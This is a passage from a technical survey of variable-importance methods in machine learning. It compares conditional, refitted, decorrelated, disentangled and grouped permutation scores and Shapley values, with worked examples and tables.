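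The formula also explains why Nicodemus and colleagues found higher conditional scores for $x_5$ and $x_6$, which were independent, than for $x_1$ and $x_2$, which were correlated and had weights of the same size. They called the higher scores inflated, but the three variables correlated with $x_1$ explain about 87% of its variance, so its ideal conditional score is only about an eighth of that of $x_5$. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) likewise finds that refitted scores for linear models fall as correlation rises, while plain permutation scores depend only on the weights.

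In Hooker and colleagues' ten-variable simulation, conditional and refitted scores put the variables in the same order for forests, neural networks and linear models, and ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ lower when they were correlated. The team also tried a hybrid score on hourly bicycle rentals with 14 variables, shuffling a column and then retraining the model. Temperature ranked high under a forest's usual permutation score but quite low under the hybrid, probably because the data also include a "feels-like" temperature. Someone choosing variables by the usual score might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which ranked higher under the hybrid.

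An earlier version of *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) recommended conditional shuffling or refitting as alternatives to plain shuffling. The later version recommends doing both, by replacing the column with conditional values and then training a new model on the changed data. One reason for the change is that the hybrid can mislead significance tests, which a later section covers.

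### Why two important variables can both score zero

If two columns are exact copies of each other, both have a refitted score of zero, however strongly the outcome depends on the value they share, because the other columns explain all of each one's variance. Zero is the correct measure of the information each column adds to the rest. For example, a laboratory that measures the same thing twice can cancel either test without losing information.

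Low scores for two variables do not show that both can be removed. In the running example, removing V1 or V2 alone gives a score of 0.026, but removing both gives 0.516, about ten times the sum. The joint score also can't be calculated from the single scores. Two independent variables with weights of about 0.16 would also score 0.026 each, but only 0.052 together. Hooker and colleagues therefore call removing or shuffling pairs of variables together, and then retraining, the most reliable check they know. The next section covers leave-one-group-out, the version for whole groups.

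The problem can arise without exact copies, or even any linear correlation. In another example from Du and colleagues, one variable is $U$, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, the other is its square, and the outcome depends only on the square. The square scores zero because $U$ determines it, and $U$ scores zero because it adds nothing once the square is known. Yet together the two variables account for everything predictable about the outcome.

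*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) makes the related criticism that refitted scores "miss the high utility of the overall group" and can be identical for variables that are not equally useful. For example, a strong variable and a weak variable both score zero if each has an exact copy among the inputs.

Du and colleagues defend the zeros, arguing that refitted and conditional scores suit people who are choosing which variables to keep or pay for, because those people want to find redundancy. But the scores poorly describe where a model's predictive signal comes from. Two methods try to describe this while still giving each variable its own score.

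### Decorrelated LOCO

Verdinelli and Wasserman ask what the refitted score would have been if $X$ had been independent of the other variables, $Z$. They keep the distributions of $X$ and $Z$ and the relationship between the variables and the outcome, and remove only the dependence between $X$ and $Z$. In a linear model the score becomes $\beta^2\,\text{Var}(X)$, which uses the full variance of $X$ instead of only the part that $Z$ doesn't explain.

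V1 then scores 0.136 instead of 0.026. That is half its plain permutation score, so for a linear model the correction undoes the conditioning and gives the formula from the last section again. V3 still ranks higher, at 0.36, because the method does not adjust for the weight V1 shares with V2.

The score depends on the function's value at input combinations that are rare or absent in the data, so estimating it still requires extrapolation. Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge this problem. In four simulated examples with 10,000 rows each, their confidence intervals for the decorrelated score contained the true value in 0% to 88% of runs, depending on the example and the kind of model.

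They did better by assuming that the outcome is linear in $X$ (or in powers of $X$), with interactions between $X$ and $Z$. When they used additive models for the rest of the function, the intervals contained the true value in 85% to 98% of runs. But coverage fell to 30% in one example with random forests, and to 0% in another with linear models. They concluded that "no method does uniformly well".

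Dividing the ordinary refitted score by the share of variance left unexplained gives 0.136 again for V1 (0.026 / 0.19). This shortcut is exact only for linear functions, and it needs good estimates. When Du and colleagues tried it with random forests on two variables with a correlation of 0.8, the relevant variable's score still shrank.

When two variables are exact copies, no data can separate their effects. Verdinelli and Wasserman think the confidence interval should then be infinitely long, a point they returned to in *Feature Importance* (2023). Correlation makes the decorrelated score harder to estimate, as it does with a regression coefficient, whereas it changes the quantity that LOCO measures. An analyst can see from a huge interval that the data cannot separate the effects, but may take a LOCO score of zero as conclusive.

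### Disentangled importance

Du and colleagues instead convert the correlated variables into the same number of independent ones and score those. They then distribute these scores among the original variables according to how strongly each original variable changes with each independent one.

For jointly normal variables, the conversion takes only arithmetic. In the running example, V1 is 0.85 times one independent variable, $Z_1$, plus 0.53 times another, $Z_2$. V2 has the same two multipliers in reverse order. The best model's term for the pair, $0.368(V_1 + V_2)$, is then $0.508(Z_1 + Z_2)$. Because $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent, each has a refitted score of $0.508^2$, or 0.258. Each of these scores is split between V1 and V2 according to the squared multipliers, 0.72 and 0.28. V1 gets 0.72 of the score for $Z_1$ and 0.28 of the score for $Z_2$, for a total of 0.258. V2 gets the same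 total.

| Score | V1 (same for V2) | V1 plus V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain permutation | 0.271 | 0.543 | 0.720 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.052 | 0.103 | 0.720 |
| Refitted (LOCO) | 0.026 | 0.052 | 0.360 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 0.136 | 0.271 | 0.360 |
| Disentangled | 0.258 | 0.516 | 0.360 |

Only the disentangled scores of V1 and V2 add up to 0.516, the loss from removing both. Each variable still ranks below V3, although either one alone would account for more of the outcome's variance than V3 does. Splitting the credit fairly between two variables does not show that one of them would have been enough.

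Du and colleagues tested the method on data where the outcome was five times $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ had no effect but was correlated with $X_1$ at 0.8. The predictable variance was 25. Ideal refitted scores would be 9 and 0, and ideal decorrelated scores 25 and 0. The disentangled scores would be 17 and 8, which gives $X_2$ almost a third of the total. Du and colleagues intend this, since $X_2$ does carry part of the signal, and they warn against using the score to decide which variables to keep.

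The result also depends on the choice of independent variables. With the conversion in the running example, two variables whose correlation approaches 1 each get half of the signal they share. In Du and colleagues' example of exact copies, one independent variable is the shared value and the other is pure noise, and each copy gets the whole signal. Du and colleagues acknowledge that changing the conversion changes the quantity being measured, and advise analysts to report which conversion they used. An interaction between two independent variables counts towards the scores of both, so the scores can add up to more than the predictable variance.

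The method needs no retraining and ran much faster than decorrelated LOCO in the paper's timings. So far its theory covers only squared error, and the conversion is hard to estimate when there are many variables and few rows.

Du and colleagues used real data on HIV viruses to predict whether a virus resisted a particular antibody. The data had 832 variables and only 611 rows. They sorted the variables into 14 biological groups and added up the scores within each, reasoning that scores for strongly correlated variables may be "less stable or less meaningful" than a score for the whole group. The three highest-scoring groups all described the site where the antibody binds or the sugar attachments that affect binding.

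## Scoring a group of variables jointly

Du and colleagues scored each variable separately and added up the scores within each group. The alternative is to shuffle the whole group at once. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests and application to multiple functional data analysis*, defined a score based on this shuffling for random forests and worked out how it relates to the scores of the single variables. Later papers call this score grouped permutation feature importance (GPFI).

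### One reordering for the whole group

The procedure differs from ordinary permutation importance only in the shuffling step. Each shuffle applies one random reordering of the rows to every column in the group, leaving the other columns and the outcomes in place. The score is the rise in the model's loss, averaged over repeated shuffles.

In symbols, with $J$ for the set of variables in the group and $X_{-J}$ for all the others:

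$$\text{GPFI}_J = \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f(\tilde{X}_J, X_{-J})\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f(X)\right)\right]$$

The bicycle model from the first section predicts rentals as twice the temperature minus half the wind speed. If temperature and wind speed form a group, the shared reordering gives each day both values from the same other day.

| Day | Rentals | Weather taken from | Temperature | Wind | New prediction | New squared error |
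|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | Day 2 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 196 |
| 2 | 29 | Day 3 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 196 |
| 3 | 17 | Day 4 | 25 | 10 | 45 | 784 |
| 4 | 45 | Day 1 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 900 |
| Mean | | | | | | 519 |

The loss was 1.5 before the shuffle, so the joint score for this one reordering is 517.5. Shuffling the two columns separately could have paired the temperature of day 2 with the wind of day 3, a combination that never occurred.

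Shuffling a group with one shared reordering keeps the relations inside the group but breaks its relations with the outcome and with every variable outside it. In the tumour data, shuffling radius, perimeter and area together gives each tumour three measurements that are consistent with one another. But compactness, which depends on perimeter and area, would keep its original value and no longer match them. *FORTE*, from engineers at Pinterest, also notes that its joint shuffles can still produce rows unlike the training data.

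For a forest, Gregorutti and colleagues reorder each tree's left-out rows, as Breiman did, and average the rise in loss over the trees. Gregorutti published the code as the R package *RFgroove*. *Interpreting neural decoding models using grouped model reliance* (Valentin, Harkotte and Popov, 2020) uses a version that works with any trained model to score frequency bands in recordings of brain activity made while people memorized digits.

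Joint scores can also show how a group's importance differs between outcomes. In *Supporting AI-Explainability by Analyzing Feature Subsets in a Machine Learning Model*, Plagwitz, Brenner and colleagues (2022) grouped measurements from brain scans of 403 people by brain region. They trained three classifiers on these measurements to predict whether a person was over 50, whether they had signs of dementia, and their sex. The cerebral cortex scored high for age and dementia but hardly mattered for sex, which that classifier predicted mainly from white matter. The hippocampus and the putamen helped only with dementia. Because the classifiers differed in accuracy (87%, 82% and 72%), Plagwitz and colleagues divided each score by the classifier's accuracy before shuffling.

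### A formula for the joint score

The formula for a single variable carries over to a group if the group's effect adds to the effect of everything else:

$$Y = f_J(X_J) + f_{-J}(X_{-J}) + \varepsilon$$

As before, the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero whatever the values of the variables, and the model has learned both functions exactly. Shuffling replaces $X_J$ with the group's values from another row, $X'_J$. The term for the other variables cancels, so the prediction error goes from $\varepsilon$ to

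$$\varepsilon + f_J(X_J) - f_J(X'_J)$$

As with a single variable, the noise drops out when this error is squared and averaged and the old loss subtracted. What remains is the average squared difference between $f_J(X_J)$ and $f_J(X'_J)$. These are independent draws from one distribution, so the result is twice its variance:

$$\text{GPFI}_J = 2\,\text{Var}\left[f_J(X_J)\right]$$

The last step needs the shared reordering because $X'_J$ would otherwise not have the same joint distribution as $X_J$. In the running example, V1 and V2 have a correlation of 0.9 and a weight of 0.368 each. Their combined term has a variance of 0.516, so the joint score is 1.03. If each column were reordered separately, the replacement values would be uncorrelated and the variance of their term would be only 0.27, giving a score of 0.516 + 0.27, or about 0.79.

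The function $f_J$ can take any form, including interactions among the group's own variables, but the formula fails if a variable inside the group interacts with one outside it. When the group contains every variable, no such interaction is possible, so the score is exactly twice the variance that the best model accounts for.

This limits the score of the full set but not the scores of single variables. In Ableidinger's simulation with covariances of 0.5 and 0.1, the two variables scored 9.3 and 6.79 individually, although the outcome's variance was 1. The formula gives a score of 1.79 when they are shuffled together.

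### How the joint score compares with the sum

If the effects also add up inside the group, the variance of the group's term is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. The joint score is therefore

$$\text{GPFI}_J = \sum_{j \in J} \text{PFI}_j + 4\sum_{j<k} \text{Cov}\left[f_j(X_j), f_k(X_k)\right]$$

where the second sum runs over the pairs in the group. If the variables are independent, the covariances are zero and the joint score equals the sum of the single ones. Otherwise the sum leaves out how the variables' contributions move together. Plagwitz and colleagues advise against adding up single scores because each one assumes that the model still has all the other variables.

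For $p$ variables with variance 1, the same correlation $c$ between every pair and the same weight $\alpha$, each single score is $2\alpha^2$. There are $p(p-1)/2$ pairs, and the covariance of each pair's contributions is $c\alpha^2$. Substituting gives

$$\text{GPFI}_J = 2p\alpha^2 + 2p(p-1)c\,\alpha^2 = \left[1+(p-1)c\right]\sum_{j \in J}\text{PFI}_j$$

When variables share the signal, the best model divides each weight by $1-c+pc$, which equals the factor $1+(p-1)c$. A single variable's score contains the square of its weight, so it is divided by this factor twice. Shuffling the group together cancels one of these divisions. The table continues the earlier one, with a correlation of 0.9 between the variables and a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome.

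| Variables in the group | Sum of the single scores | Factor | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.543 | 1.9 | 1.032 |
| 5 | 0.232 | 4.6 | 1.065 |
| 10 | 0.118 | 9.1 | 1.077 |

The sum of the individual scores falls towards zero as the group grows, while the joint score rises slightly because ten variables carry slightly more information than one. The joint score also corrects the ranking in the running example. V1 and V2 score 0.27 each, below V3's 0.72, but as a pair they score 1.03.

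With a negative correlation, the factor is less than 1, so the joint score is below the sum of the single scores. For two variables with a correlation of −0.5, each single score was 3.92, and the joint score is also 3.92, half the sum of 7.84. For correlations below −0.5, the joint score is lower than either single score. Shuffling both variables together preserves the balance between two large opposing terms that shuffling one variable destroys, so it removes only the smaller difference between them.

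The joint score depends on the covariance of the contributions, so the contributions of positively correlated variables can partly cancel out if the variables have opposite effects. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of age and medication. Older patients have a higher risk of disease and tend to take more medication, which lowers the risk.

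Their own score involves no shuffling. A generalized additive model is a sum of one fitted curve per variable, sometimes with terms for pairs, so each variable's contribution to a prediction can be read off directly. A variable's importance is the average absolute size of its contribution. For a group, they first add the contributions in each row and then average the absolute totals:

$$I_J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_{ij})\right|$$

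Contributions with opposite signs cancel before averaging, so the joint score can never exceed the sum of the single scores. Bosschieter and colleagues tested it on simulated data with a million rows. When one variable was a copy of the other, the model split the signal evenly and the joint score was about twice each single score. When $x$ and $z$ were independent and the outcome was 1 if $x$ exceeded $z$, the joint score was slightly above each single score. Making $x$ and $z$ highly correlated reduced the joint score below either single score.

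This score does not square the weights, so the individual scores of correlated variables fall much less short of their joint score. In the running example, V1 and V2 would score 0.29 each and 0.57 together, which is nearly the sum of their individual scores. Each still looks less important than V3, which would score 0.48. The larger shortfall under permutation importance is partly due to measuring squared error.

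### Simulated groups

Gregorutti and colleagues compared a group's joint score with the sum of its variables' individual scores in forests trained on 1,000 simulated rows. The group had between 1 and 16 variables, and the data included an equal number of irrelevant variables outside it. They repeated each experiment 500 times.

When the variables in the group were independent and their effects were additive, the joint score and the sum of the individual scores overlapped, both for linear effects and for sine and cosine curves. With a correlation of 0.9 between the variables, the joint score was larger than the sum in both cases. As the group grew, the joint score rose and the sum fell. In the linear case, the formula gives a joint score of 1.79 and a sum of 0.12 for 16 variables.

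Gregorutti and colleagues then tried groups in which only one variable mattered. With independent variables, the joint score again matched the sum, because the irrelevant variables added nothing to either. With correlated variables, the sum was significantly higher than the joint score, when the two should have been equal. They attribute this to a problem that Nicodemus and colleagues had documented, which is that forests tend to overrate irrelevant variables that are correlated with relevant ones. Shuffling the group together probably reduces the problem, since it counts the forest's use of irrelevant variables in place of the relevant one only once and creates no implausible combinations of values within the group. The joint score did not change as the group grew from 2 to 16 variables.

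(The covariances that Gregorutti and colleagues list for the linear independent group and for the correlated group with one relevant variable are impossible for two or more variables. Those results can show a pattern, but the sizes of the scores mean little.)

In the last experiment, the variables were independent but neighbouring ones interacted. The outcome was the sum of the variables plus the products of neighbours, with the last variable also multiplied by the first. Even without correlation, the joint score differed from the sum of the single scores. For three or more variables, the ideal single score is 6 for each variable, while the joint score is 4 per variable. Shuffling either variable in a product destroys that product, so the sum of the single scores counts each interaction twice.

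The two coins from the first section are an extreme case. Shuffling the results of either coin or both makes the model wrong half the time, so each coin scores 0.5 and so does the pair. A joint score below the sum of the individual scores can therefore come from opposing effects, interactions or a forest's errors with correlated variables, and we can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

### Aircraft landings

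Gregorutti and colleagues applied the joint score to a problem where single scores would have been almost useless. Airlines want to know which aspects of an approach lead to long landings, which can end with an aircraft leaving the runway. The data covered 1,868 flights by one company into one airport. Aviation experts chose 23 flight parameters, such as airspeed, altitude and elevator position, each recorded for the 512 seconds before touchdown.

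A wavelet transform converted each curve into 512 numbers describing its shape at different moments and time scales. This gave 11,776 columns, which the team reduced by setting to zero coefficients that were negligible across all flights. Each parameter's remaining coefficients formed a group, so each parameter got one score. The team then applied recursive elimination to the groups, removing one parameter at a time. When groups differ in size, the team divides the joint score by the number of variables, a step examined in a later section.

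Across 100 random splits of the flights into training and validation data, the procedure always kept the same five parameters. The average error was lowest with ten parameters, but it was nearly as low with five. The most relevant parameters included the elevator positions, angle of attack, deviation from the glide path, aircraft weight, airspeed and engine speed.

Several parameters came in natural pairs, such as the left and right elevators. The team merged six of them into three larger groups, one for the elevators and two for engine speeds, and recomputed the scores. The ranking stayed the same. They had already suspected that correlation between the parameters was too weak to distort the scores, because the ranking with all parameters present was close to the ranking by how often elimination kept each one. The unchanged ranking supports this, but the check is coarse, because a pair's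 score can rise considerably without changing the ranking.

The same method can show when a parameter matters. For each of 50 moments during the approach, the team shuffled, as a group, all the coefficients that describe the curve at that moment. Altitude mattered between 460 and 400 seconds before touchdown, when the aircraft levels off, and again in the last 60 seconds. The angle of attack mattered between 200 and 100 seconds before touchdown. The team reports that the altitude result agrees with what safety experts know about the approach.

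### Substitutes outside the group

A joint score includes the importance that individual scores leave out when variables in the group can substitute for one another. If the substitutes are in another group, the group scores leave out importance in the same way.

Gregorutti and colleagues, for example, simulated ten curves, four of which affected the outcome, with weights of 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2.5. They then added ten noisy copies of each of the two most influential curves, for a total of 30, and treated each curve's coefficients as a group. The two most influential curves and their copies scored much lower than the other two relevant curves. Recursive elimination still reached its lowest error with about five curves, whereas one-off elimination needed about twelve.

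Whether this is a fault depends on what the analyst wants to know. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2022), in *Grouped feature importance and combined features effect plot*, define three further scores. One of them shuffles variables, and the other two retrain the model. Group-only permutation importance, or GOPFI, starts from the loss when every variable is shuffled and measures how much the loss falls when the group alone is left intact:

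$$\text{GOPFI}_J = \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f(\tilde{X})\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f(X_J, \tilde{X}_{-J})\right)\right]$$

Leave-one-group-out, or LOGO, removes the group's columns and trains a new model, $g_{-J}$, on the rest. It is the group version of LOCO:

$$\text{LOGO}_J = \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, g_{-J}(X_{-J})\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f(X)\right)\right]$$

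Leave-one-group-in, or LOGI, trains a model $g_J$ on the group alone and compares it with a model $g_0$ that uses no variables and always predicts the average outcome (or the most common class):

$$\text{LOGI}_J = \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, g_0\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, g_J(X_J)\right)\right]$$

The table shows what each score measures and its ideal value in the running example, first for a group containing only V1 and then for V1 and V2 together.

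| Score | Question | V1 | V1 and V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPFI | How much does this model's loss rise if the group is scrambled and the rest is intact? | 0.27 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| GOPFI | How much does this model's loss fall if the group is intact and the rest is scrambled? | 0.76 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| LOGO | How much worse would a model trained without the group be? | 0.026 | 0.516 | 0.36 |
| LOGI | How much better than no variables at all is a model trained on the group alone? | 0.49 | 0.516 | 0.36 |

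The scores for V1 disagree widely because V2 can replace it. The pair and V3 have no substitutes elsewhere, so the two permutation scores agree, and so do the two refitted scores at half the value. In an additive model, the formula for the joint score gives the gap between the permutation scores as

$$\text{GOPFI}_J - \text{GPFI}_J = 4\,\text{Cov}\left[f_J(X_J), f_{-J}(X_{-J})\right]$$

GOPFI is therefore higher when the group's contribution tends to rise and fall with that of the other variables. Au and colleagues think it has limited use as an importance measure on its own and define it mainly for computing grouped Shapley scores, the subject of the next section.

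They compared the scores in a simulation with 1,000 rows and three groups of ten variables. The variables in groups A and B were noisy versions of one hidden quantity, $U$, and those in group C were noisy versions of another, $V$. The outcome was $2U + V$ plus a little noise. They trained a support vector machine, which can fit curved relationships. The last two rows of the table show the values for an ideal model that splits the weight of $U$ evenly between A and B.

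| Group | GPFI | GOPFI | LOGO | LOGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.64 | 6.04 | −0.01 | 3.93 |
| B | 2.57 | 5.90 | 0.00 | 3.93 |
| C | 1.75 | 1.76 | 1.01 | 0.58 |
| Ideal, A or B | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Ideal, C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Together, the LOGO and LOGI scores show that one of A and B is needed and either will do. By LOGO alone, A and B would appear worthless and only C would appear to matter, but by LOGI, A or B alone is the best single group. This is why Au and colleagues recommend always reading the two scores together. The permutation scores show that the trained model uses both A and B, but not that one could replace the other. LOGI was the least stable score here. For group C, its standard deviation across ten rounds of training and testing was 1.01, larger than the score itself.

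The scores also disagreed on real data. Au and colleagues trained forests to predict the heat value of 129 fuel samples from humidity, a near-infrared spectrum (231 columns) and an ultraviolet-visible spectrum (134 columns). Every score ranked the near-infrared spectrum first. A model with only the ultraviolet-visible spectrum had a mean squared error 15.74 lower than predicting the average. But leaving this spectrum out of the full model also lowered the error, by 2.14. With so few samples, this small drop could be chance. A laboratory that already measures the near-infrared spectrum still has little reason to pay for the other one.

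### Checking a list of variables for removal

Joint shuffling also takes little compute, so it can be used to check such a decision before retraining. The Pinterest engineers tested 189 groups of variables in a model that ranks content. Shuffling each group alone had either left the model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) unchanged or raised it, so none of the groups had looked useful. The individual rises added up to 6.55%, but shuffling all 189 groups together raised the AUC by 3.08%.

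They then added the groups to the shuffle one at a time, starting with the least important. The improvement peaked at 3.90% after 64 groups and then declined, because 68 of the 176 additions that changed the AUC lowered it. So the model relied on some of these variables, but only once their substitutes had been shuffled. The sum of the individual changes could even have the wrong sign. When the model predicted whether a user clicks through, the individual changes added up to a 10.7% fall in AUC, but shuffling everything together raised it by 2.0%.

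A joint shuffle still measures how much the existing model relies on the variables, so the engineers retrain before they remove any. For another model, which scores search results using 111 variables, they chose nested sets of 32, 48 and 59 variables. Removing any one of these sets and retraining (the LOGO comparison) barely changed accuracy on stored data. But in a live experiment with users, the model without the 59 variables did worse on one of the secondary safety metrics, so the engineers removed only 48.

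### Reliance and added information in a sky survey

The sky survey study mentioned earlier, *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS--WISE photometric classification* (November 2026), shows how much a joint score can change while the variables it describes stay the same. The study used forests trained on 3.65 million objects to tell galaxies, quasars and stars apart. It measured performance with the macro-F1 score, which is the average of the three classes' F1 scores. A class's F1 score combines the share of its members that the model finds with the share of the model's labels for that class that are correct.

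The three size measures were an object's apparent radius, the radius on a logarithmic scale and a compactness value that is almost one divided by the radius. A tree can make the same splits with any of them, so they are nearly exact copies of one another. Their joint score was three times the sum of their single scores. Five colours measured in visible light had single scores that summed to 0.047 and a joint score of 0.092.

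Even the joint score makes size look negligible, because the model also had each object's redshift, the stretching of its light that for galaxies and quasars indicates distance. Redshift alone scored 0.53, 80% of the total. It is almost enough to identify stars, because their redshift is close to zero. The researchers then trained another model without redshift and repeated the joint shuffles.

| Group | Joint score with redshift | Joint score without redshift |
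|---|---|---|
| Redshift | 0.5312 | – |
| Visible-light colours (5) | 0.0923 | 0.2927 |
| Infrared colours (2) | 0.0190 | 0.2508 |
| Size (3) | 0.0021 | 0.1422 |
| Surface brightness (1) | 0.0182 | 0.1326 |

The score for size rose 68-fold. Stars appear as points of light and galaxies appear extended, so a model without redshift has to use size to separate them. Both scores are correct, but they describe different models. The second might be too low, because surface brightness, which depends partly on the radius, was in a separate group and stayed intact.

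The researchers interpret 0.1422 as how much the model relies on size, not how much information the size measures add. They base this on a comparison of models trained without redshift. Ten raw variables, including the radius, gave a macro-F1 of 0.9507. Adding the logarithm of the radius, compactness and surface brightness gave 0.9492, whereas adding visible-light colours gave 0.9531. The researchers caution that differences below about 0.003, which include both of these, are only indicative.

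The comparison shows that the derived measures add nothing beyond the radius, but not how much worse the model would perform without any information about size. To measure that, the researchers would need a LOGO score, from a model trained without the radius and everything calculated from it.

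## Shapley values for variables and for groups

How much V1 adds to a model's performance depends on which variables are already in it. V1 alone accounts for 0.49 of the outcome's variance, but it adds only 0.026 when V2 is already in the model. A variable's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every order in which the variables could enter. Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the variables and the winnings are the model's performance.

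### Adding the variables in every order

The calculation needs a payoff $v(S)$ for every set of variables $S$. Let the payoff be the variance of the outcome that the best model using only those variables accounts for, so the empty set pays nothing. Put the $p$ variables in some order, add them one at a time, and record how much the payoff rises when variable $j$ enters. The Shapley value is the average rise over all $p!$ orders:

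$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} w(S)\left[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\right], \qquad w(S) = \frac{|S|!\,(p-1-|S|)!}{p!}$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ that leaves out $j$, and the weight $w(S)$ is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in $S$ come before $j$.

The twelve variables of the running example can enter in 479,001,600 orders. Ten of them are independent of V1 and V2, so the contributions of V1 and V2 depend only on which of the two enters first.

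| Order | V1 adds | V2 adds | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 before V2 | 0.490 | 0.026 | 0.516 |
| V2 before V1 | 0.026 | 0.490 | 0.516 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.516 |

V3 adds 0.36 wherever it enters the order. The increases along any one order add up to the final payoff, so the Shapley values do too. V1 ranks below V3, as it does with the disentangled scores. If V1 had nine substitutes instead of one, its Shapley value would be 0.054.

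Adding a variable never lowers the variance the best model explains, so these Shapley values can't be negative or exceed the total. Ableidinger's two variables with permutation scores of 9.3 and 6.79 have Shapley values of 0.57 and 0.33, which add up, apart from rounding, to the 0.89 they explain together.

*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) recommends the method partly because other ways of dividing variance among dependent variables can produce negative importances. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) objects that the Shapley value gives credit to proxies. In Du and colleagues' test case, for example, $X_2$ mattered only as a proxy for $X_1$. $X_1$ alone accounts for 25, $X_2$ alone for 16, and the two together for 25. The Shapley values are (25 + 9)/2 = 17 for $X_1$ and (16 + 0)/2 = 8 for $X_2$, the same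 as the disentangled scores. Whether 8 is too much for $X_2$ depends on whether the analyst wants to know where the signal can be found or what produces it.

Opposite situations can produce the same Shapley shares. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) notes that a variable's share includes both its interactions and its correlations. The two coins from the first section account for all of the outcome's variance together (0.25) and none of it separately, so each gets 0.125. If the data instead held one perfect predictor in two identical columns, each column would also get 0.125. An analyst could safely delete one of the identical columns, but deleting either coin would leave the other with no predictive value.

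Shapley values also depend on the choice of payoff. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) reports that much of the regression literature uses Shapley values to divide $R^2$, sometimes without naming them. Outside linear regression there is no generally accepted measure of fit to divide, only various substitutes for $R^2$.

### Groups as players

Au and colleagues define grouped Shapley importance by letting whole groups enter one at a time. With $l$ groups in a collection $\mathcal{G}$, the formula is the one above with groups in place of variables:

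$$\phi(G) = \sum_{S \not\ni G} w(S)\left[v(S \cup \{G\}) - v(S)\right], \qquad w(S) = \frac{|S|!\,(l-1-|S|)!}{l!}$$

The payoff can be either GOPFI or LOGI. For an ideal model, LOGI is the variance explained, so the group of V1 and V2 gets 0.516. This ranks the pair above V3, as the joint permutation score did.

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the same idea to single predictions. It builds on SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a popular method that divides one prediction among the variables. The payoff for a set of variables is the model's average prediction over rows that have the same values for those variables as the row being explained. The groups' shares add up to the difference between that row's prediction and the average prediction.

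Grouping also makes the exact calculation possible. The exact Shapley value of one of 50 variables is a sum of $2^{49}$ terms, and sorting the variables into five groups reduces this to 16 terms per group. Jullum and colleagues trained a random forest on 10,302 car insurance records with 23 variables, which they sorted into personal information, track record and car information, because three values are easier to read than 23. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three claims in five years, personal information lowered the predicted chance of a claim and the track record raised it.

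### When a group's value equals the sum of its members' values

Instead of treating a group as one player, an analyst could compute Shapley values for the single variables and add them up. To see when the two agree, split the payoff into terms, one for each set of variables $T$:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} d(T)$$

For a single variable, $d$ is its payoff alone. For a pair, it is the pair's payoff minus the two single payoffs, and so on upwards, each term being whatever the smaller sets leave unexplained. The Shapley value divides each $d(T)$ equally among the variables in $T$. When groups are the players, it divides $d(T)$ equally among the groups that have a member in $T$. Write $g(T)$ for the number of those groups. The difference between the two methods, which Au and colleagues call the remainder, is then

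$$R_G = \phi(G) - \sum_{j \in G}\phi_j = \sum_{T:\,T \cap G \neq \emptyset} d(T)\left[\frac{1}{g(T)} - \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|}\right]$$

If $T$ lies entirely inside the group, the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0. If $T$ has one variable inside and one outside, the bracket is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The smallest set with a nonzero bracket has three variables, two of them from the same group, and the bracket for that group is 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6.

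Jullum and colleagues prove that the remainder is zero if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are independent of one another. No term then spans two groups. V1 and V2 meet these conditions in the running example, so their group value of 0.516 is exactly the sum of their individual values, 0.258 each.

The equality fails when there is redundancy across groups. Suppose A, B and C are copies of one variable that predicts the outcome perfectly, so that any one of them alone gives the full payoff of 1.

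| Set | Payoff | $d(T)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any one copy | 1 | 1 |
| Any two copies | 1 | −1 |
| All three copies | 1 | 1 |

Each copy has a Shapley value of 1/3, because it enters first in a third of the orders and adds nothing otherwise. If A and B form one group and C stays on its own, there are two players. Each enters first in half the orders, so each gets 1/2. The group's value is 1/6 less than the sum of A's and B's individual values, and C's value is 1/6 more than before, as the formula gives.

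The grouped values are easier to defend than the sums. The sum makes the pair twice as important as C only because the pair has two columns, and anyone could raise a data source's total by duplicating a column. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum, which also takes longer to compute. But grouped values of 1/2 and 1/2 do not show that either group would be enough on its own. Checking that requires both LOGO and LOGI.

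Au and colleagues interpret the remainder as a measure of the higher-order interactions that a model has learned between groups. The three copies show that this can't be right for every payoff, since the outcome there depends on one quantity and nothing interacts. It does work for the permutation payoff, GOPFI, which Au and colleagues used in their experiments. For an ideal additive model, the GOPFI of a set $S$ is

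$$v(S) = 2\,\text{Var}[f] - 2\,\text{Var}[f_{-S}]$$

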